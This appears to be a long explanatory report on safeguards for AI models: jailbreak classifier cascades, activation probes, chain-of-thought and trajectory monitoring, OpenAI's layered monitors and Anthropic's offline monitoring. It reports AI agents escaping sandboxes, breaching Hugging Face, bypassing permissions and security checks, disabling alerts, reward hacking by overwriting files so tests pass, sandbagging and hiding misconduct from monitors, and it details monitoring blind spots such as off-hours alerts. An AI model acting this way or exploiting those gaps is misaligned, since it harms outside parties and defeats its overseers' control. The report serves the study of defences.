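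A cascade can't catch a harmful exchange that its first classifier, which uses less compute than the second, fails to escalate. If the first classifier escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stops 95% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of the attacks collected in their own tests.

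### Reading activations with a probe

Even a cheap classifier has to process the whole conversation separately. An activation probe avoids most of that work because it uses numbers the guarded model has already computed. For each token t, the researchers join the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, aₜ, and the probe computes:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and w · aₜ is the weighted sum. The learned number b shifts the result up or down. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

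Scores for single tokens are noisy. A harmless answer about gardening might produce one very high score at the name of a pesticide, and a system that reacted to it would stop the answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the raw scores, zₜ = w · aₜ + b, over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 of the 16 tokens score −4 and the pesticide scores 6. The pesticide alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average score is about −3.4, which gives only 3%. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the average would be 2 and the probability 88%, even though no token scored as high as the pesticide. Averaging therefore favours sustained evidence of harm over isolated spikes. The probe performed worse with windows much longer or shorter than 16 tokens. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires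 storing only one number.

The training labels caused another difficulty because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same words. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give that shared opening a probability of harm near 50%. The researchers instead weighted each position in proportion to e raised to its averaged score. Low-scoring positions have almost no influence on training, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty.

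Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks from earlier tests got past the probe. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so the probe and the classifier could each catch some of what the other missed.

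The final system runs a probe on every exchange. When the probe's score is high enough, the system also runs the Haiku classifier and combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026, run on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

### How much the 2026 system improved

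Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, using their own version of the 2025 system as the baseline for compute:

| Design | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
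| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the saving in compute. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system, so the final system can run on every conversation.

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, compared with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their version of the old design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The simpler cascade refused less than the final system. At all these rates, most users would rarely notice the classifier, though people who work in chemistry or biology would notice it more often.

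The final system also did well against human attackers. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This is strong evidence that the system takes a lot of work to break, but weaker evidence that it is more robust than the earlier designs. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If each discovery was independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. At the cascade's rate, they would have done so about half the time. The comparison is also inexact because the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between rounds.

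No participant in the cascade's bug bounty found a universal jailbreak that met the success standard, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort, find universal jailbreaks for the cascade. A bug bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore does not prove that none exists. The final system may have similar flaws that more skilled or persistent attackers could find.

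### Stricter thresholds in production

Anthropic used a much stricter setting for Claude Fable 5 because the model is more capable. A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of being refused. At launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% from the earlier trial, since a session can contain many exchanges and the new rules covered most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity.

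Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which may unlock only these probably harmless requests. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding work.

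These interruptions fall unevenly, which an average over all sessions doesn't show. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, includes a chart showing a fallback rate of 100% for the model on the ProgramBench test. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

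Developers can reduce false positives in ways other than raising the threshold. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now get through more often, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) gives the same figure for Fable 5.1, released in September, along with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

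These percentages are only reductions in interruptions, and Anthropic did not give the starting rates. Anthropic says the retrained biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests but gives no recall figure, so users cannot tell whether it now misses more of them.

The two-step design is also in everyday use. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 runs a probe on every request, and a second model judges whatever the probe flags. The checks cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's words.

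### When no single answer looks harmful

Constitutional Classifiers work best when the content itself is harmful. Instructions for purifying a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a developer can describe them in a rule and generate thousands of examples. An AI agent's actions are often harmful only because of their context. The command that deletes a company's backups is the same whether or not an administrator authorised it. Anthropic makes this point about high-risk security work, where a legitimate test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation.

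Classifiers can still stop an agent when its individual steps look like forbidden content. In Anthropic's own tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. A plan of ordinary-looking actions is harder to catch. An agent might list files, check which copies are newest, change a storage setting and delete a folder, all of which also happen in routine maintenance. An exchange classifier could in principle connect these steps if it receives the earlier conversation, but it is trained to recognise forbidden content rather than harmful combinations of permitted actions. A plan spread over several sessions may never appear in one conversation. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to find attacks that span many requests, but searching old records can come too late to stop them.

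Longer tasks also make false positives more disruptive. If a classifier wrongly stops 0.05% of exchanges, a person who asks ten questions will almost never be interrupted. An agent that takes 1,000 steps, each with the same independent risk, has a 39% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once.

The training examples are also based on the assumption that the danger starts with a user's request. A misaligned agent could delete the backups without asking for or writing anything the constitution forbids. Developers can train probes and other monitors for agents, but these monitors need examples of harmful conduct as well as harmful content, and a record of what the agent has done so far.

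## Monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions

An agent's plan to destroy a company's backups can consist entirely of ordinary maintenance steps. A monitor can recognise such a plan only by looking at the steps together and comparing them with the task the administrator set. It is much more likely to succeed if it can also read the agent's reasoning.

### Following a whole task

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in ways OpenAI's tests had not revealed. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, and OpenAI was using it internally on a limited scale. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During one evaluation, it left its sandbox and published results on a public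 website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack. In another case, it got past a security check through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI suspended access to the model.

Short tests can easily miss such behaviour. A model with a 0.1% chance per hour of trying to get around a restriction would do so in 0.1% of one-hour tests and about 9.5% of 100-hour tasks. The real difference may be larger, because a model that turns to forbidden methods only after the permitted ones have failed may never reach that point in a short test.

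OpenAI responded in part by monitoring whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and results during a task. This helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one in 10,000 agents that maintain backups is sabotaging them, and certain steps are three times as likely in sabotage as in honest maintenance. After one such step, the chance of sabotage is about 0.03%, which is too low to justify interrupting the agent, and a monitor that judges each action separately never gets a higher estimate. A monitor that uses the whole trajectory would put the chance at about 2.4% after five such steps and 86% after ten, if the steps are independent. In practice the chance would rise more slowly, because honest maintenance also tends to involve several of these steps together.

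OpenAI's new monitor reads an agent's trajectory as the agent works and looks for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. This approach suits cases where the model misbehaves on its own, but it does little against misuse because the user who receives the alert may be the one trying to cause harm.

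Rereading the whole record after every action takes a lot of computing. Over 1,000 actions, the monitor would read the equivalent of about 500,000 actions. If it rereads the record only after every 50th action, that falls to 10,500, but the agent can take 50 actions between checks. The developer has to decide how many actions to allow between checks.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. The company gives no numbers, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in every replay, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A stricter reviewer might also have given a higher severity rating to one missed case, which included unsuccessful attempts to enter other employees' computing environments.

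OpenAI also built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, was glad OpenAI had withdrawn the model but warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is heading for a much worse one. The replay can't rule this out, because it tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI had already found.

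### Why written reasoning is informative

An agent's actions often don't reveal its motive. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to monitoring notifications. A monitor that saw only the command could not tell this misunderstanding from an attempt to avoid detection. Some other misbehaviour can't be identified from actions. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities gives wrong answers, just as a model without those abilities would.

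*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons why a model's reasoning may fill this gap. The first is that models need to write to solve hard problems. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token's information through a fixed number of layers. Results from a late layer cannot flow back to an earlier one, so a model can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down. It can then take in what it wrote at the first layer and continue from there. The chain of thought serves as working memory, much as paper does for someone multiplying two six-digit numbers.

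An agent trying to secretly destroy backups might have to work out which copies exist, when staff check them, and which to delete first. If it can't do all of this in its activations, it has to write some of it out in its reasoning. People may still fail to understand what it writes, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. But models learn to write from vast amounts of human language, and by default they use words in their reasoning much as people do.

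The other reason is that models tend to reason aloud even when they don't need to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" when they misbehaved. Models are this open partly because the training of reasoning models usually rewards the final result and does not judge the reasoning directly, which puts little pressure on them to make their reasoning look harmless.

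Monitors can rely more on reasoning that a model needs for a task than on reasoning it writes out of habit. A habit can disappear if the model learns that someone monitors its reasoning, or if training for brevity teaches it to skip steps. Reasoning that the model needs in order to succeed is harder to drop. Many of the plans that developers fear most fall into this category, since a long attack that has to avoid detection probably requires a lot of thought. But the need to reason offers no protection against harm that takes little thought, such as deleting a folder with one command. Companies are giving agents access to more and more things that a single command can destroy.

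A model's written reasoning can omit a factor that influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on hard problems, including a medical diagnosis task. They compared the models' answers with and without particular facts about the patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that met this condition, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned its influence.

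Their explanation is that a model may need written reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values step by step, then account for the patient's age in a single pass through the network. Similarly, an agent might need to write out lengthy reasoning about how to free disk space, while a preference for harming the company affects which files it chooses without appearing in the text.

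Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when what the monitor is looking for takes many consecutive steps to compute. They note that an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues very likely met this condition and found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability. A detailed plan for sabotage is more like what that experiment tested than like a bias in a diagnosis. The new result is therefore a good reason not to treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof of good motives, but a weaker reason to doubt that monitors can find elaborate plans.

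Developers can also make reasoning less informative by accident. OpenAI has found that when training penalises reasoning that reveals misconduct, a model may continue the misconduct but stop mentioning it. For this reason, NDTV Profit reports, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers a misalignment monitor, and keeps the example in training. The company's training guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Training may then keep rewarding cheating that a monitor has already found, so the guidelines recommend cleaning up the training tasks and adjusting the graders to penalise exploits. This way, a model can lose reward for its actions without being penalised for its reasoning.

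### Measuring monitorability

Before relying on a model's reasoning, a developer needs to know how much it reveals. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of tests for this in December 2025, and other researchers have since adopted them. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applied six of the tests to 12 models, explains how they work. A separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and some information about the task, but not the final answer, and tries to predict something about the model's behaviour. The tests cover three kinds of prediction:

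- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint that favours one answer. The monitor has to recognise whether the change influenced the model.
- Process tests ask whether the reasoning reveals a step in the solution, such as the use of a particular theorem in a maths problem.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the response has a certain property, such as code that cheats on its task.

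The main measure is g-mean squared. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that flags 90% of harmful commands and 0.5% of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.995, or about 0.9. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags nothing scores 0 × 1 = 0. Averaging the two factors instead of multiplying them would give both of these useless monitors 0.5.

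G-mean squared gives missed harmful actions and false alarms equal weight, but developers often need to weight them differently. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate gets the same score as one with 99.5% recall and a 10% false positive rate. On the earlier example's 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless delete commands, the first monitor misses ten harmful commands and raises 50 false alarms. The second misses fewer than one on average but raises 1,000 false alarms. The measure is therefore better for comparing how much different models reveal than for deciding where to set an alarm threshold.

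Intervention tests have another complication, because nobody can tell whether a hint influenced any single answer. Researchers can only compare rates. If a model picks an option 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint must have influenced at least this share of the hinted picks:

(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75

If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in only 30% of those picks, it reveals at most 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%, of the cases where the hint had an influence. Bürger and colleagues use this calculation but leave out the false positive half of the measure. They argue that researchers usually cannot tell from such experiments which answers the hint did not influence, and therefore cannot reliably count false positives.

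A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch more than one that reads only its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases this view on earlier experiments in which models openly described exploiting flaws in their tasks or following instructions planted by outsiders. The benefit depends on the type of misbehaviour. Bürger and colleagues cite one study in which monitors that read the reasoning caught cheating on coding tasks very reliably, and another with mixed results for deliberate underperformance. A monitor that sees both reasoning and actions can also catch contradictions between them, such as when an agent writes about clearing temporary files while it deletes the backups.

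High scores on these tests are most reassuring when the model is not trying to hide anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that most of the risk may come from people or models trying to evade the monitor, and recommends having a team of attackers test it.

### Choosing the monitor

A developer also has to decide which model should monitor the agent. A weaker, trusted model is unlikely to be able to help the agent sustain a long deception, because it could not carry one out itself, but it may fail to interpret what the agent is doing. A model as capable as the agent can interpret more of its behavior but may have the same fault it is meant to detect.

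A weak model can monitor a stronger one much more easily when the stronger one reasons openly. In experiments that OpenAI published in 2025, GPT-4o read the reasoning of o1 and o3-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. BGR's *Frontier AI Like O3-Mini Can Cheat To Achieve Goals And Then Lie* calls GPT-4o the "dumber" AI, but the stronger models often wrote in plain English that they were about to cheat. Understanding "Let's hack" takes far less skill than finding a deliberate flaw in 2,000 lines of code. A weak monitor therefore loses more than a strong one when models stop writing such things down. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, acknowledges a decrease in monitorability.

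OpenAI has since used stronger monitors, choosing GPT-5.4 to watch its internal coding agents, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. More recently, it found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenAI cautioned that Sol had an advantage because the monitor's instructions had been optimised for it, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*.

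If similar training has taught both the agent and its monitor that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the monitor can read an honest description of the shortcut and fail to flag it, even if the two models are not colluding.

Suppose a strong monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts when it works as intended and none when it shares the agent's fault. A weaker, trusted monitor catches 70% in either case. The strong monitor has the higher expected recall as long as the chance of a shared fault is below about 22%, since 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.7. Developers have no good way to measure that chance, and expected recall doesn't reflect how differently the two monitors fail. A strong monitor with the shared fault misses every attempt. If the weak monitor's errors are independent, it misses three attempts in a row less than 3% of the time. But its errors may not be independent, because the same trick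 could get past it every time.

A developer who can afford to run both monitors can let either one raise an alarm. Assuming their errors are independent, the pair would catch 97% of attempts if the strong monitor is sound and 70% if it is not, but it would also raise more false alarms. OpenAI's use of Sol is a compromise between the two approaches. Sol is less capable than Astra, but it comes from the same company and may have some of the same faults.

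### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring system in October 2026. Like the cascade that guards chatbots, it uses little computing power on most activity and more on suspicious cases. OpenAI numbers the automated layers from 0 to 3.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes that inspect activity at every token the model generates, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can recognise unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends on a random 5% of the activity they do not flag.

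OpenAI can use this sample to estimate how many harmful cases the probes miss. If the later layers find 3 harmful cases in it, the probes probably missed about 60 in total. If the probes correctly flagged 240 cases over the same period, their recall was about 240 out of 300, or 80%. An estimate from 3 cases is rough, and it leaves out anything that the later layers also miss. The sample is much less useful for stopping a particular plan, because any one case the probes miss has only a 5% chance of further review. If the same blind spot causes 45 separate misses, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

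Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It receives the same context that the agent had when it acted, so it can check, for example, whether an administrator really asked for a deletion. OpenAI uses this reviewer without the probes for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding successful results, and for its internal use of Codex. The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and when the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because a long-running agent may work for hours before its turn ends.

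Cases the reviewer flags go to Layer 2, an agent that investigates them. It can examine the purpose of an evaluation, read transcripts from earlier context windows, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment. In the backup example, it might discover that the administrator approved the deletion the day before, or that the approval was a note the monitored agent had written to itself. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for cases that need intervention, while the alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

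Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, including network logs, other system records and information about past incidents. An agent's account of its work may be incomplete or false, and a network log can record a connection that the account leaves out. OpenAI applies this layer to sensitive work such as internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. For other activity, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

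People see a case only after the automated layers have flagged it, although the most urgent alerts usually reach them within 15 minutes. Misses accumulate as they do in the chatbot cascade, so if each of four layers forwards 95% of the real cases it receives, people see only 81% of them. Without the layers they would see far fewer, because nobody could read that many transcripts.

OpenAI's monitoring is broadest for its most capable models. Diario TI reports that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most activity by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI says it relies more on monitoring and sandboxing during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. The attack on Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity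 evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running, one of the gaps the company later acknowledged.

OpenAI gives customers a narrower version of the monitor. It covers tool use by models above OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, but only through some of the company's interfaces, and it may have less context for customers whose data OpenAI has promised not to keep. The monitor can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff.

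METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the internal system and found that some activity it was supposed to cover could have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, but neither organisation evaluated the later changes. OpenAI's description of the current system gives no detection rates, so outsiders can judge its design and coverage but not its recall.

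### Anthropic's internal monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates asynchronous monitoring from blocking interventions. Asynchronous monitoring runs alongside or after an agent's work, without holding up each action. Much of Anthropic's asynchronous monitoring is offline, meaning it reads records of what agents have already done. Blocking interventions include sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can stop an internal agent's action. OpenAI also monitors its training runs asynchronously, though some critical alerts can pause the work automatically. At both companies, the monitors with the most evidence may therefore reach a conclusion after the first harmful action, so sandboxes and permissions have to limit the damage until then.

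Anthropic's monitoring coverage in August was less complete than the coverage OpenAI described in October. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, reports that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. It also describes a case in which an agent bypassed its permissions, and Anthropic could not confirm part of its own account because it had no monitoring record. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Part of the difference between the two companies may therefore be due to the two months between their reports.

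Anthropic also relies heavily on evidence that its models are not dangerously misaligned. According to its risk report, severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", but if it exists, catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report rates mitigation as "likely" for known misalignment and for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The lower confidence about pervasive misalignment makes sense, since a fault that affects a model everywhere would also affect any copy of it used as a monitor. Three METR researchers assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but they worked from the report alone and call their review relatively lightweight.

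Anthropic later used offline monitoring on a much larger scale, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for other such cases. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

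The first stage depended on visible signs of internet access, so Claude's motives could not affect it. The second stage used Claude to judge Claude, so the judge could have had the same motives as the model it was judging. Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring, but limited evidence that the method would catch incidents Claude might not recognise as serious.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents because it missed some evaluations with internet access. The fourth took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find the missing transcripts until August.

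## Acting on a detection

A detector only produces a score or an alarm, so the developer has to decide in advance what should happen next. The software can hold the agent's action until a monitor or a person reviews it. It can also stop the whole run, alert someone while the agent keeps working, or save the record for a later investigation. The right choice depends mainly on how quickly the agent could do damage and whether anyone could undo it.

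### From holding an action to investigating it later

Holding an action means that the software receives the agent's command but does not run it yet. In the backup example, the delete command waits and the files survive. Holding actions slows the task. If an agent issues 1,000 commands and each waits ten seconds for a check, the task takes almost three hours longer. If only its 20 delete commands wait, it takes about three minutes longer. Holding actions also limits what developers can learn about how a model would act without that safeguard, a drawback that OpenAI notes in blocking safeguards.

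After a refusal, the agent is still running and can try again. Suppose a check catches 90% of harmful commands. An agent that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past the check, and an agent that learns from each refusal what triggers the check would do better. If the first catch ends the run, the agent's chance falls to 10%, because its first harmful command has to get through. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) therefore wants developers to permanently lock out a model that keeps trying to get around a security system, as they would an employee who did the same.

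Stopping a run requires a mechanism that works on every job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November for its research systems. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitoring system sends a request to end a job, Control Room stops the model's output to that job within 35 seconds. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold a critical safeguard. If Control Room becomes unavailable, no job gets any output, so none can continue without the check.

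Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for an intrusion that takes days, but the agent that wiped PocketOS's database needed only nine seconds. Cutting off a model's output also does not stop a program that the agent has already started on another machine.

Alerting a person makes sense when the evidence is ambiguous and a needless stop would be disruptive. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when unsure is a sensible default because a needless pause wastes some time and computing, while a real intrusion could do far more damage.

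The rule works only if someone is available to apply it. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts active around the clock for all activity. Only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Alerts about other activity go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal use of Codex. This is understandable. If a team received 50 alarms a night and one in 1,000 was real, it would lose 20 nights' sleep for each real incident, and its members would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them properly. But if alerts go out only during working hours, a problem that arises at 6 p.m. on Friday could go unnoticed for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

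OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would protect the company at night and at weekends, but any false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would interrupt legitimate work.

A later investigation can draw on far more evidence than a monitor has while the agent is working, though it can't prevent the harm that prompted it. It may also find other victims. After the attack on Hugging Face, a review found that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, according to a statement OpenAI (2026) published in July and later updated. The company could then notify the services' owners.

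### Which actions need a check first

An action is reversible if someone who discovers a problem can restore the earlier situation without too much expense, effort or harm. Reviewers can examine reversible actions afterward, but they have to check irreversible ones beforehand, because finding the problem later doesn't undo the damage.

A developer can estimate whether holding a particular kind of action is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, q the share of harmful actions that the check would stop, and L the loss that would remain after a later review had repaired what it could. If holding one action costs c, the developer should hold it when:

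p × q × L > c

Suppose one backup deletion in 10,000 is harmful, holding each deletion for a check stops 90% of the harmful ones, and losing the only backup would cost the company $5 million. Each check then prevents an expected loss of $450, so a $5 check is easily worth it. Now suppose the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days. If a reviewer finds the harmful deletion within that time, the company loses perhaps $2,000 in staff time, and the expected saving from each check falls to 18 cents, less than the check costs.

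In this example, the archive of deleted files helps more than a better detector could. Developers can often make actions reversible in similar ways, for instance by delaying an agent's emails or saving the previous version of every file it edits. Even a slow monitor may then detect a harmful action in time for someone to stop or undo it.

Some losses are permanent whatever the developer does. Nobody can get back a customer's medical records once an outsider has copied them. A reversible step can also lead to an irreversible one. An administrator can cancel a new permission in seconds, but the agent may already have used it. Changes to an agent's permissions, and anything that weakens the monitoring, therefore need checking before they take effect, even though they are easy to undo.

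An action that can be undone at first can also become irreversible later. Anthropic did not find the transcripts of its January incident until August, and an archive that keeps files for 30 days would have deleted its copies about six months earlier. A developer who plans to review actions later has to finish the review while they can still be undone.

The software should hold any command that removes or changes the last copy of something. If it holds only commands named "delete", an agent can replace a backup with an empty file and destroy the same data without triggering the check. To recognize a last copy, the software must know where the copies are.

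### The July and September incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' abilities, and its misalignment monitors were not running. The agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the first escape attempts to 9 July and the breach to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, then published an account on 16 July. OpenAI employees found clues in their logs the following weekend. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

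The missing monitors explain only part of this delay, because OpenAI also responded inadequately to the problems it did detect. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet, and that an alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

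OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded, layered monitoring switched on. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. An alert can prevent harm if the alert, the review and the stop together take less time than the agent needs to cause it. Here, a review of up to 30 minutes and a 35-second stop after the alert would have left more than 29 hours before the breach.

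OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI also knew what the monitors needed to find, so the result is better evidence about this attack than about a new one. The replay tested only whether the monitors would raise an alarm, not whether staff would have acted on it, and the response to the June alert gives some reason to doubt that they would have.

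The timing might also have mattered, because the breach began on a Saturday. The alert in the replay would probably have arrived before the weekend. But under the schedule Diario TI describes, an alert about an evaluation on Friday night could have waited until Monday, the last day of the breach.

In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models and strengthened their containment.

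Eighteen minutes is much faster than a week, but still too slow to stop an agent that needs only one command to do its damage. Response time probably made a large difference, but comparing the two incidents can't show how large because they also differed in other ways. The July agents were working on a test of cyberattacks, and the September model might never have gone on to attack anyone.

A third incident took place at UK AISI, which was testing OpenAI models. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

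### Penalising harmful thoughts

Once a monitor has caught an agent cheating, developers have an example of the behavior they want to eliminate. If they then penalize the model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, alarms will become rarer, but the model may have learned only to avoid triggering them.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported the original experiment in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and had another model check its chain of thought for reward hacking, earning reward without doing the task as intended. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a model that replaced 19 project files with non-functional copies until all the tests passed. Two main ways of cheating affected nearly all the training environments, and the researchers had to fix the underlying weaknesses by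 hand.

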